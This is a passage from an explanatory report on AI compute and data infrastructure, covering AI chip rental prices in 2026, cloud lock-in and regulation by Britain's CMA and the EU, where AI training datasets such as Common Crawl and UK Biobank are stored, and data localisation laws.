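The best evidence for the first fear is an internal note from 2023, in which one provider admitted that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed many chips for a short time and could not commit to long deals. But AI chips were scarce everywhere that year, and a provider with no stake in any developer would also have preferred customers who signed for longer. The note therefore does not show that the partnerships were the reason start-ups went without chips. The staff had documents only from the five partners,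 with none from the start-ups or other providers, and wrote that they were not accusing anyone of breaking the law.

In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported the report in part and dissented in part, joined by fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority had looked into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and closed both cases.

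### Buying from several providers

FTC staff worried that a developer might never be able to leave its first cloud provider. Since then, OpenAI and Anthropic have both found other providers. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and it also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. OpenAI received 20% of the revenue when Microsoft sold access to OpenAI's models, but it has received none since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

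Anthropic has also turned to suppliers other than its investors Amazon and Google. In April 2026 it signed large expansions with both and added CoreWeave. It then agreed to rent from its rival SpaceX all of Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2.

In May, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's deal to rent computing power from SpaceX would cost up to $15 billion a year, more than double Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025. The deal has since grown. Sen reports that Anthropic has now committed up to $120.5 billion through 2029, and that its payments will reach $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. Google also rents from SpaceX, for about $920 million a month.

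These are ordinary rentals, at least in the sense that the supplier's main reward is rent. Musk says that the agreements are fairly short and that either side can end them. Anthropic could therefore lose a large part of its compute if its rival decided that Grok needed the chips more. But SpaceX would have to find a new tenant if Anthropic left, and this may already be happening on a small scale. SemiAnalysis reported in late November 2026 that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to others at around $5 an hour each, or about $2.2 billion a year in total. Neither company has confirmed the report, and Musk had said a week earlier that Anthropic would probably keep renting and might want far more.

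Meta owns millions of H100-equivalents but now also rents a large amount of computing power. In 2025 it signed deals with Google, CoreWeave and Nebius, another neocloud, and reportedly with Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that these deals total $7–8 billion a year if the Oracle deal lasts six years. Meta may also begin renting out some of its own chips.

A developer with several suppliers can bargain, and it can keep working if one of them refuses to serve it. But there are still few suppliers, and only a buyer that can promise billions of dollars has five of them competing for its business.

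### What a thousand chips cost

A start-up that wants to train a model on 1,000 H100s for thirty days needs 720,000 chip-hours. The price depends on where it looks. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares an index of what neocloud customers paid in mid-October with the median price in 36 advertisements. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the AWS price for advance bookings in its main American regions.

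| Price | Per chip-hour | Bill for 720,000 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to neoclouds | $2.74 | $1.97 million |
| Advertised, median | $3.53 | $2.54 million |
| AWS, booked in advance | $5.97 | $4.30 million |

The start-up may not get the lowest price. A customer who signs for a year usually pays less per hour than one who signs for a month, and a neocloud with a full order book has no reason to take the smaller job. These prices cover the chips but not the start-up's engineers.

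Buying 1,000 H100s would cost $25 million to $35 million, not including servers. Renting them at $2.74 per chip per hour would cost the same after 380 to 530 days of continuous use. Owners must also pay for electricity, servers and staff, which delays the break-even point, so buying makes little sense for a company that needs chips for a month.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, about $5.7 million an hour, it would spend the start-up's $1.97 million in about 21 minutes. One month of Anthropic's payments to SpaceX alone, at the full rate of $3.1 billion, would cover about 1,570 such bills. Because large buyers get bulk discounts, the gap in chips is wider than the gap in spending.

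### Rental prices in 2026

The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour. At those rates, the cost of renting 1,000 chips for thirty days rose from $1.22 million to $1.69 million. A customer who signed in October kept the lower price for the rest of the contract, while one who waited paid more, if it could find chips at all.

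SemiAnalysis gives several reasons for the rise. AI agents that write software and carry out long series of tasks need a lot of inference, and so does video generation. Memory chips had also become several times more expensive, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some operators then delayed or cancelled new clusters, which made the shortage worse. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was buying by OpenAI and Anthropic. The two explanations are compatible, since much of the new demand was for those companies' models.

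Rents rose faster for newer chips than for the H100. Between January and October 2026, they rose 35% for the H100, 160% for the H200 and 120% for the B200, which is from the later Blackwell generation, according to Andreessen Horowitz's figures from the trading platform Ornn. Prices can also jump within weeks. Ornn's rental price for an H100 went from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). A month's delay would have added about $425,000 to the start-up's bill.

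Prices for some chips stopped rising in November. Contract prices for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell by 10% that month, according to SemiAnalysis, the first monthly fall for many types of contract. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports a smaller drop in a different index, from $7.72 an hour for a B300 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. A year earlier, the price was $4.55 an hour. Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute produces the index, says that new American restrictions on Chinese customers left data centres in Asia with spare chips, which they are now trying to rent to Americans.

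Large and small customers may be seeing different markets. Musk says prices are falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips where network speed matters little, and rising for large, well-connected blocks. He rents out large blocks, so he gains if customers believe this. But SpaceX cut its prices for smaller Blackwell clusters in November, from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Prices for older chips were still rising. Ornn's price for an H200 went from $4.56 in early September to $6.53 in late November.

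Customers have had few ways to check such claims, because most contracts are private and their terms vary widely. On 4 December, S&P Global, whose Platts division has long published reference prices for oil and gas, began a weekly report on compute to accompany its new daily prices for four Nvidia chips. The prices cover chips rented on demand and chips that the provider can take back at short notice, but not the large contracts through which OpenAI and Anthropic get most of their compute.

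## Why customers find it hard to leave a cloud provider

OpenAI and Anthropic rent from several cloud providers at once, but most customers stay with the first one they chose. After investigating the market for nearly two years, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found in its *Summary of final decision* (2025) that under 1% of customers switch provider each year. Some customers stay because they like the service, while others are locked in, meaning that leaving would cost them more than it saved.

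Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, found in its *Cloud services market study final report* that providers compete mainly for customers who are new to the cloud. Once those customers have joined a provider, their data, software and contracts make it expensive to leave.

### What keeps customers in place

Providers charge egress fees by the gigabyte when data leaves their cloud. The CMA found that these fees most affect small customers and those who store a lot of data but buy little else. The fees also give rivals less reason to try to win another provider's customers.

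Software often makes it hard to switch cloud providers. Each provider sells its own databases and tools, and a program written for one provider's tools needs changes before it can use another's. If a company that analyses its sales with BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, moves to Amazon, it has to learn a different product and rewrite whatever doesn't work there.

Even customers who rent only bare machines depend on the provider's identity and access management system, which controls which employees and programs can read which files. Each provider has its own format for these rules, so a customer who switches has to translate them. A large company may have thousands of rules, and a mistake in translation could expose private data. A trained AI model is easier to move because it is a set of files, but code tuned for Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips needs more work before it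 runs well on Nvidia's.

The staff who run a customer's cloud systems have usually learned one provider's tools, and the CMA found that their skills don't transfer easily. A customer that switches has to retrain them or hire others.

Many large customers also promise to spend a certain amount over several years in return for a discount. Suppose a customer promises to buy services listed at $10 million a year and gets 10% off, so it pays $9 million. If it moves services listed at $2 million to a rival and loses its discount on the rest, it still pays its old provider $8 million. The rival has to charge less than $1 million, half the list price, for the customer to save anything.

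The CMA nonetheless concluded that rivals can compete profitably against these agreements, and that the agreements do not harm competition in their current form. The example above is a harsh case, because the customer loses the whole discount at once. A customer can also negotiate a smaller commitment when its contract ends.

Cloud providers often give start-ups credits, which let them use the cloud for free up to a certain value. A young company tends to build its product with the tools it can use for free, and by the time the credits run out, its data and software depend on those tools. Smaller providers may be unable to match the offer. In 2025, the CMA did not think credits were harming competition, but it warned that they could if they became more generous.

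The last obstacle is specific to Microsoft, which sells both a cloud, Azure, and software that many organisations depend on, such as Windows Server and the SQL Server database. Customers who own licences for these products mostly can't use them on Amazon's or Google's cloud. Amazon and Google can supply some of the products, but the CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged them more for a product than it charged Azure customers. If Amazon pays $100 for a licence that an Azure customer gets for $80, Amazon has to rent out its machines for $20 less than Microsoft to offer the same total price.

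### What it costs to move a petabyte

A petabyte is a million gigabytes, about as much as a large hospital group might hold in medical scans. AWS has long listed the same falling scale of egress fees for its main American and European regions:

| Data moved in a month | Fee per gigabyte | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First 10,000 gigabytes | $0.09 | $900 |
| Next 40,000 | $0.085 | $3,400 |
| Next 100,000 | $0.07 | $7,000 |
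| Remaining 850,000 | $0.05 | $42,500 |
| **One petabyte** | **$0.054 on average** | **$53,800** |

Rewriting software has no list price, so suppose that it takes five engineers six months and that each costs $150,000 a year. That comes to $375,000, or seven times the egress fee. At this rate, the fee would be the larger cost only if one engineer could do the rewriting in less than about four months. The customer also has to pay both providers during the move.

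The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) expects AI coding agents to reduce the engineering effort of switching, "at least to a degree". Even if they cut the engineers' work by four-fifths, the rewriting would still cost $75,000, more than the fee. The first migration agents were also better suited to moving customers into a cloud than out of one. Microsoft launched one in November 2025 that mainly helps companies move from their own machines to Azure.

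A customer with little data pays almost nothing to move it out. A million clinical notes of 5 kilobytes each take up 5 gigabytes, and AWS and Microsoft let every customer take out 100 gigabytes a month for free. The Kenyan hospital could therefore move its notes and its tuned model out of Frankfurt at little or no cost. Moving its scans would cost more because they take up much more space.

### Why computing follows the data

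Large datasets tend to draw computing to where they are stored, an effect engineers call data gravity. Egress fees are one cause. Suppose the hospital keeps a petabyte of scans with one provider and finds cheaper chips at another. Renting chips from its current provider for two weeks costs about $12,700, but moving the scans would cost $53,800 at list price. The move would not be worth it even if the new chips were free, so the hospital trains its model where the scans already are.

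The fee matters much less to a customer with a large computing bill. The start-up that needs 1,000 H100s for thirty days would save about $2.3 million by choosing a neocloud over AWS, and moving a petabyte would cost only about 2% of that. Data gravity is therefore strongest for organisations with a lot of data and a modest need for chips, such as hospitals and archives.

Moving a petabyte of data also takes about nine days over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and about 93 days at 1 gigabit a second. Programs that query a database many times a second slow down if the database is in another company's data centre, so customers tend to keep the two together. Each new program then produces more data in the same place.

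This is one way that control of storage could become control of AI. *Public procurement needs a route out of Microsoft lock-in* (2026), a TechRadar opinion article by a consultant critical of Microsoft, argues that competing AI tools stop making financial sense once licensing terms have drawn an organisation's core data into Azure. The arithmetic above supports this for customers with large archives, but an organisation whose AI tools need only a few documents at a time can send them to another company's model for very little.

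### The British investigation

Ofcom referred the cloud market to the CMA for investigation in October 2023. In its July 2025 decision, the CMA found that competition was not working well. Microsoft and AWS each had 30–40% of the infrastructure market, and both had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% higher than in a well-functioning market, customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year, though the 5% was an illustration, not an estimate.

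Customers gave mixed evidence on egress fees. According to ITPro's *CMA review reveals conflicting views on UK cloud competition*, long-term customers were largely unconcerned about fees and licensing, although they accepted that these could get in the way of a move. The CMA's *Appendix O* suggests this may be because other barriers stop customers before they work out the fee, so they don't name it as decisive. The petabyte example fits this explanation, since the rewriting costs so much more than the fee.

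The evidence on Microsoft's licences was stronger because it included data as well as opinions. The CMA compared the prices Microsoft charged, and found that customers used some of its products far more on Azure than on Amazon's or Google's cloud. It thought the difference was too large for customers' preferences alone to explain.

The group that ran the investigation recommended that the CMA consider giving AWS and Microsoft "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let the regulator impose binding rules on each company. In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary steps on fees and technical barriers. Kirkwood (2026) notes in *UK Cloud Regulator Opts for Voluntary Commitments, Launches Microsoft Investigation* that this departure from the group's advice has prompted debate about whether the regulator is doing enough.

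The steps improved on programmes that AWS, Google and Microsoft had started in early 2024 to waive fees for departing customers. The CMA's *Appendix N* (2025) describes the tight conditions on those programmes. AWS required advance approval and gave enough credit to move the stored data once, although a customer running on two clouds during a move may need to send some of it twice. Microsoft refunded the fee only after the customer cancelled all its Azure subscriptions.

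British customers now have 180 days to move without paying, up from 60 at Microsoft and 90 at AWS. Both old limits were too short to move a petabyte at 1 gigabit a second. Customers can also leave a single service without closing their account. Customers who use two clouds at once pay no more than the provider's own cost for moving data between them. AWS and Microsoft also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

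Microsoft had made no material progress on licensing, so in May 2026 the CMA opened a separate investigation into its business software. In October the CMA proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status in business software. The CMA has until 13 February 2027 to decide, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). If it goes ahead, it could impose rules on how Microsoft licenses its software for use on rival clouds.

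The CMA could still open a full investigation of the two clouds. In November it began asking developers about permissions and about Kubernetes, free software for running applications in much the same way on different clouds, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026). Its focus has moved from the fee towards the technical barriers, which probably cost customers more.

### The EU's two laws

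The EU started with the Data Act, which covers every cloud provider. Since January 2024 the act has limited switching charges to the costs directly linked to the move, and from 12 January 2027 it will ban them. The ban will also apply to companies that never offered free switching, such as IBM, which told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority that it would charge European customers at cost until then.

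On that date the $53,800 bill disappears for an EU customer who leaves, but the $375,000 for rewriting remains. The Act is also meant to reduce the rewriting cost, by making data easier to export from providers. AWS has published a register of the formats in which customers can export data from its more than 200 services. This helps a customer move its data into another database, but the customer must still rewrite the programs that use it. The Act doesn't cover the Kenyan hospital, which rents in Frankfurt but isn't an EU customer, so the hospital would depend on the providers' voluntary programmes.

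The Digital Markets Act applies only to companies that the European Commission names as "gatekeepers", or important gateways between businesses and their customers. The Commission began investigating AWS and Azure in November 2025. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both were gatekeepers, although neither met the law's numerical thresholds. The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition* reports that the Commission cited lock-in, high switching costs, and investment that seemed to have far outpaced that of competitors.

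The Commission also thought that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud. A year earlier, the CMA had found that AI had only a limited influence on that choice, though it expected the influence to grow. Both findings may be right, since companies adopted AI quickly in the months between them. But the Commission's view is preliminary, and Amazon and Microsoft have had the chance to contest it.

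The Commission had not announced a final decision by early December 2026. CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reports that two people with direct knowledge of the matter said on 30 November that it would name Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as gatekeepers within weeks. The companies would then face new conditions, not yet published, on top of the existing rules against favouring their own services. According to Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*, they would have six months to comply and could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

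### The providers' replies

Amazon says that Europe's cloud market is already competitive and that the Data Act already covers the ability to combine clouds, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change*. Price changes don't settle whether the market is competitive, since the CMA found that some cloud prices had risen in recent years and others had fallen. High returns over several years are harder to reconcile with strong price competition, at least for the two largest providers. The rise in AI chip rents in 2026 is little evidence either way, because neoclouds with far fewer captive customers raised their prices too.

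Amazon also warns that more regulation would discourage investment, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act*. The investment is large, and customers told the CMA that they valued their cloud providers' quality and new products. But large providers have lower average costs than small ones, and the CMA thought that their spending might also deter newcomers. Nobody can test whether gatekeeper rules would reduce investment until the rules apply.

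Microsoft says in *Working constructively with the UK CMA to support customer choice* (2026) that its changes in Britain ensure customers can "continue to" run their work in the clouds of their choice. Large customers often use several clouds but spend most of their money with one. Few small and medium-sized customers use more than one. The CMA cautions in *Appendix I* that its estimates show only the rough scale of multi-cloud use.

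Microsoft also complains that the Commission has overlooked Google's growth. Google is gaining on its rivals, but a provider can do this by winning customers who are new to the cloud, even if its rivals' existing customers don't switch.

A low switching rate could also mean that customers are satisfied. The removal of fees in Britain partly tests this, because some customers held back by fees should now leave, while satisfied customers would stay. AWS and Microsoft have agreed to tell the CMA how many customers use the new terms, and the regulator plans its next update for spring 2027.

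## Where the datasets used for AI are kept

Computing tends to happen near where data is stored, so whoever stores a large collection has some say over who trains on it, and where. Web text is the most important collection for language models and supplies most of the trillions of tokens in a large training run. Scientific databases are smaller, but some tasks depend on them entirely. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict protein shapes using about 170,000 structures that laboratories had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Health and government records cover illness, income and schooling in more detail than the web does. Large platforms also hold posts, videos and private messages, most of which they don't share.

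| Kind of data | Example | Where it is | Who pays for storage | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | Common Crawl | Amazon's cloud, Northern Virginia | Amazon | Common Crawl, a non-profit |
| Datasets that developers share | Hugging Face | The company's cloud storage, by default in the US | Hugging Face and paying customers | Whoever uploads the dataset |
| Genetic sequences | Sequence Read Archive | US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with copies in Amazon's and Google's clouds | Mainly the US government | The NIH |
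| Health records and genomes | UK Biobank | Amazon's cloud, London | Amazon | UK Biobank and the public bodies that supply records |
| Government and social surveys | UK Data Service | British universities | A public research council | The service, with the data's producers |
| User data | Facebook and Instagram posts | Meta's data centres | Meta | Meta |

### Web text in Northern Virginia

Common Crawl is a Californian non-profit whose software visits billions of web pages a month and saves copies. It says its archive holds over 300 billion pages. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) called Common Crawl, which had only a handful of employees, essential to the progress of generative AI. Common Crawl's main crawl engineer told Mozilla that the archive was still very small compared with the whole web.

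Common Crawl's data is free to everyone but easier to use from inside Amazon's cloud. Common Crawl's *Get Started* advises Amazon's cloud customers to work in the Northern Virginia region, where the connection is faster and they avoid transfer charges. Everyone else can download the files over the internet, but 300 terabytes of raw pages would take about four weeks at 1 gigabit a second. Amazon stores the data for free, but users pay for their own computing, as Common Crawl explained when it joined Amazon's free hosting scheme, so the free storage probably brings Amazon some customers.

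Hosting Common Crawl's archive gives Amazon little control over it, because anyone may copy it. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts models and datasets for developers, mirrors some of the crawls. In *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, the developer davanstrien analysed the index of the April 2026 crawl, about 2.19 billion pages, directly from that mirror without downloading it. If Amazon ended its sponsorship, Common Crawl would need a new host, but developers would keep the copies they have.

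The location of a dataset matters for copyright. Common Crawl distributes copyrighted pages from the United States and relies on fair use, an American legal doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Researchers in countries with stricter rules have shuffled the order of sentences, or published only pointers to the pages in the archive, to avoid distributing readable copies themselves. Under Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, users also may not resell access to the service and must respect the terms of the websites it has crawled.

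On Hugging Face, the person who uploads a dataset chooses its licence, can make people ask for access, and can delete it. Hugging Face can also take a dataset down, for instance after a copyright complaint. Neither can recall copies that other people have already made.

### Genetic archives, public records and user data

The American government's Sequence Read Archive holds the raw output of DNA sequencing machines from laboratories around the world. It exchanges public records with a European archive in Britain and another archive in Japan, so the American government could close its own archive without destroying most of the public data.

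Genetic data from people who took part in medical studies is less widely available. The NIH keeps much of it in controlled archives, and researchers have to apply for access. On 4 April 2025, the NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from those archives. It needed no new law because it runs the archives and decides who may use them.

The UK Data Service is the main repository for British surveys and population data, and it depends on funding from the Economic and Social Research Council. According to its *Beyond 10,000* (2026), its staff work with data producers to manage suitable access conditions. A ministry that supplies a sensitive survey can therefore ask for tighter rules than a university that supplies an anonymous one.

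Outsiders have the least access to user data, because the same company may own the data, the machines that store it and the AI models that learn from it. Meta began training its models on the public posts of adult users in the EU in May 2025, after giving them a chance to object. Its competitors have no equivalent right. X changed its terms in June 2025 to forbid developers from training models on its posts, and Google reportedly pays Reddit $60 million a year for the use of its content. A company that scrapes public pages without permission risks a lawsuit, and it can't scrape private messages.

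### Bringing the analysis to the data

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds genetic, medical and lifestyle data on 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. From 2012 it let approved researchers download the data, but this became impractical once it had sequenced every volunteer's whole genome. The collection is now around 30 petabytes, according to AWS, and would take about nine months to download at 10 gigabits a second.

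In 2021 UK Biobank therefore opened a platform on which researchers analyse the data without taking it away. DNAnexus, an American company, supplies the software, and DNAnexus' *Key concepts* gives the location as Amazon's London region. Since mid-2024 nearly all new projects have had to use it. UK Biobank (2026) describes the rules in a report by its oversight committee, and a project goes roughly like this:

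1. The institution shows a record of legitimate health research. It must work from a country that is not under British, American or EU sanctions. UK Biobank's staff check each researcher's affiliation and run the names through sanctions software.
2. The team applies with a project that is health-related and in the public interest, and undertakes to publish the findings.
3. The institution signs a three-year contract, which it cannot negotiate, and which forbids it to pass on the data.
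4. UK Biobank releases the data to the project's workspace on the platform, without names, addresses or health service numbers.
5. The researchers upload their own code, rent virtual machines beside the data and run the analysis.
6. They take out the results, such as a table of genes linked to a disease, but leave the volunteers' records where they are.

UK Biobank charges £3,000 to £9,000 for three years of access, depending on the data, or £500 for students and researchers in lower-income countries. Computing costs extra. Undated notes by the UCSF Francis Lab, an American research group, list prices of about £2.34 an hour for a machine with 64 processors, £0.0141 a month to store a gigabyte and about £0.04 to transfer a gigabyte out.

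At that storage price, 30 petabytes would cost about £423,000 a month, or £5 million a year. Amazon surely pays less than its list price, and rarely used files can go into cheaper storage, but the sum gives an idea of what its donation is worth to the charity. In return, thousands of research teams rent computers from Amazon. UK Biobank (2025) plans to put the cloud contract out to tender and to open a new platform in 2028, so Amazon could lose these customers.

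Companies as well as universities can apply to use UK Biobank's data. Projects must be about health, so a developer can't use the records for a general-purpose chatbot, and institutions in sanctioned countries are excluded. Some researchers who qualify can't afford to take part. Many universities have supercomputers that their staff use for free, but researchers can't use them for this data because they have to analyse it on UK Biobank's platform. In The Transmitter's *Data access changes to UK Biobank stir unease in neuroscientists*, Timothy Raben, a geneticist at Michigan State University, said his yearly research costs would double if he ran all his analyses there. UK Biobank has since offered each new project £1,000 in computing credits until summer 2026. The change may have helped small laboratories without a supercomputer, since they can now rent computing time by the hour.

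The Kenyan hospital could probably pay the £500, but it would also have to show a record of health research. To train one model on both its own patients' records and the British volunteers', it would have to send its records to London, because the volunteers' records can't go to Nairobi.

### The data that got out

medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), written by British privacy campaigners, complained in March 2026 that the charity seemed to run the platform without checking what researchers took out of it. In April an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that its data was for sale on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace that belongs to Alibaba. The charity found three listings. At least one of them appeared to include all 500,000 volunteers, according to Murray (2026), in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*.

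The sellers got the data without breaking into the cloud. In one case a postgraduate used the login of a colleague who had permission, and in another a temporary hospital employee did much the same. The platform blocked direct downloads of the volunteers' records, but it let researchers take out the results of their analyses without anyone checking the files first. DNAnexus looked for unusual downloads only after they had happened.

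Alibaba removed the listings at the request of the British and Chinese governments. UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data, though its committee concedes that it had limited opportunity to verify the facts independently. The data was stored in London under British law throughout, but the charity still needed the cooperation of a foreign company and a foreign government to get the listings removed.

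The British government then asked the charity, which is legally independent of it, to suspend access. The suspension shut out more than 20,000 researchers, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. It also gave public bodies a veto over the reopening, because they supply the volunteers' health records. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* lists their approval as a condition. The state has further control through family doctors' records. When the government agreed in February 2026 to let UK Biobank's researchers use them, NHS England, which runs the health service in England, took on the legal responsibility, as Digital Health's *UK Biobank to get access to GP patient data for research* (2026) reports.

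In *UKB-RAP* (2026), Collins, the charity's chief executive, set out a plan to reopen the platform in stages from September. At first researchers would not be able to take out any results. Staff would then check small numbers of files by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. The committee's timetable has the automated system finished between April and June, and the committee estimates that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. The platform did not reopen in September. By the autumn outside experts had declared it secure, but the charity was still waiting for the public bodies. The University of Manchester has invited a UK Biobank trainer to explain the staged return on 16 December (*UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting*, 2026).

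An output check is harder to design for AI than for statistics. A reviewer can read a table of averages, but nobody can tell by looking at a trained model's parameters whether they contain someone's medical history. The committee thinks there is a reasonable prospect that a user could prompt a model trained on the volunteers' records to reproduce them. If the Kenyan hospital trained a model on the platform, it might get permission to publish the model's accuracy but not to remove the model from the platform.

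The older copies are a bigger problem. UK Biobank let about 1,500 institutions download data before the 2024 change, and around 700 have not confirmed that they deleted their copies when their contracts ran out. UK Biobank can audit them, ban them or take them to court, but it can't delete files stored in another country.

The EU is building HealthData@EU, its own infrastructure for research on health records. The detailed rules for it would apply from March 2029, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The underlying EU law also requires researchers to work inside secure environments and lets them take out only data that doesn't identify anyone, so the same difficulty with trained models will arise there.

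### Whose data the models learn from

A dataset's storage location is a poor guide to where its contents come from. Common Crawl's software can find pages in any country, yet English made up about 43% of what it had collected when Common Crawl wrote to a British copyright consultation. In March 2023, English made up 46% of documents, and no other language reached 6%. By comparison, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimates that about 26% of internet users speak English.

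Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* counted 122 languages that each had under 0.1% of the pages in a 2026 crawl. For eight of them, including Kashmiri and Swati, the share rounded to zero. These shares come from Common Crawl's own statistics, but the 1.7 billion in the title is much less certain because Keenable had speaker estimates for only seven of the languages.

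Tracing pages to countries is harder. Common Crawl publishes a breakdown by continent based on the endings of web addresses. This method counts a site ending in .ke as Kenyan, but it can't place a Kenyan newspaper at a .com address.

Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, collected nearly 4,000 public datasets of text, speech and video released between 1990 and 2024. They recorded who had made each one, where its contents came from, and which languages it covered. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) reports that organisations in Africa and South America, where almost a quarter of humanity lives, had created less than 0.2% of all the tokens or hours of recording in these datasets. The number of languages and countries in the data had grown, but their relative shares had barely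 improved since 2013, because English and Western collections were growing too.

This count covers who made the datasets, who may not be the people whose lives they record. An American university can build a good Swahili dataset, for example. *AtlasNLP* (2026), an attempt to map language datasets to countries, recommends reporting who made a dataset separately from whom it represents. Its compilers often could not identify the country because nobody had recorded it. A stated origin may also be wrong. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) found two datasets whose descriptions implied that native speakers had written the text, although their own methods sections contradicted this.

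The imbalance also affects how people judge models. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from a public collection of chats that researchers use to evaluate chatbots, and compared their languages with the UN agency's estimates of internet users. English made up 76% of the chats and Chinese 1.8%, compared with Chinese's 19% share of internet users. Only one conversation was in Arabic, when about 31 would have matched its share of internet users. The sample reflects who visited one website, so it doesn't measure training data. But a developer that tunes its model to please those visitors is mostly pleasing English speakers.

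None of these audits covers the private data used to train the leading commercial models. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points out that their developers have stopped disclosing what is in the training data, and infers from the models' weaker results in other languages that the imbalance persists. That inference is reasonable, but a model could also do badly in Hausa because its developer put less effort into tuning it for Hausa speakers.

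Moving the servers would not change how much of the data is in English. A copy of Common Crawl in Nairobi would contain the same share of English as the one in Virginia. Latam-GPT, a project to train a model on Latin American data, instead collects material that the usual datasets lack.

### When a site fails or a government withdraws data

On 26 September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon while workers were moving the batteries. The fire and the emergency shutdown stopped about 700 government systems, including mobile identity cards and postal banking. Most could be rebuilt, but G-Drive, an online store where about 125,000 civil servants kept their working files, lost 858 terabytes of data. No other copy existed because, officials said, the store had been too large to back up.

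That explanation is hard to accept on cost alone, because storing another 858 terabytes would cost about £12,000 a month at the price in the UCSF Francis Lab's notes. The government may have had good reasons not to put its files in a commercial cloud, but it could have kept a second copy in another of its own buildings.

The UK Web Archive, which has collected British websites for over two decades, went offline after criminals attacked the British Library's computers in 2023. The library recovered the files but had to rebuild the systems for searching and reading them from scratch (British Library, *UK Web Archive restored*, 2026). When it reopened the archive on 26 October 2026, readers could search only material from December 2022 or earlier. Readers can see most of the sites only in the reading rooms of a few libraries, so the archive is much less useful than Common Crawl for training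 models.

A government can also withdraw data on purpose. Starting in late January 2025, American agencies took down thousands of web pages and some datasets to comply with President Trump's executive orders on gender and diversity. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention removed the results of its long-running survey of teenagers' health, among other things. Doctors sued, and in February a federal judge ordered the health agencies to restore their pages.

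Harvard Law School's library had meanwhile copied more than 311,000 datasets from data.gov, the government's public catalogue. The collection came to 16 terabytes, which would cost about £226 a month to store at the same price. Public data like this is cheap to preserve, provided that someone copies it in time and the licence allows it. But a library can only save the answers teenagers have already given. If the agency stops asking, the dataset gets no new answers, and a model trained on it gradually goes out of date.

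Estonia has gone furthest in planning for the loss of its own data centres, partly because it fears an attack by Russia. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies of essential registers, such as those for land and population, in a data centre belonging to the government of Luxembourg. The rooms have protection modelled on an embassy's, so Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonia's consent, and Estonian law governs the data. If the machines in Estonia were destroyed or seized, the state could still use the copies to prove who owns each house.

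The "data embassy" depends on Luxembourg keeping its word and on a working connection between the two countries. It also suits registers better than AI datasets, because registers are small. Keeping a second copy of UK Biobank's collection would cost up to £423,000 a month at list price. Before sending it abroad, the charity would need its volunteers' trust and probably the consent of the public bodies that supply their records.

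## Laws that restrict where data may go

Many governments require companies to keep certain data in the country, or let it leave only on conditions. These laws affect AI because most countries have few AI chips, so a developer often has to send the data to another country to train on it. Estonia, by contrast, deliberately keeps copies of its registers abroad.

### What the laws require

Some laws require only a local copy. Kenya's 2021 data protection regulations list purposes in which the state has a strategic interest, such as running elections and providing primary or secondary health care. An organisation that handles personal data for one of these purposes must either process it in a Kenyan data centre or keep at least one working copy there. The hospital in Nairobi keeps its original records in Kenya, so this rule doesn't stop it from sending a copy to Frankfurt.

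Russia's law is stricter. From 2015, companies that collected personal data from Russian citizens had to store it in a database in Russia first, and could then send a copy abroad. Since July 2025, an amendment known as FZ-23 has forbidden companies to use foreign databases when they collect the data. They can still export it afterwards, under the regulator's supervision. *The Impact of the Russia-Ukraine Conflict on the Cloud Computing Risk Landscape* (2025) cites the amendment as a typical storage mandate.

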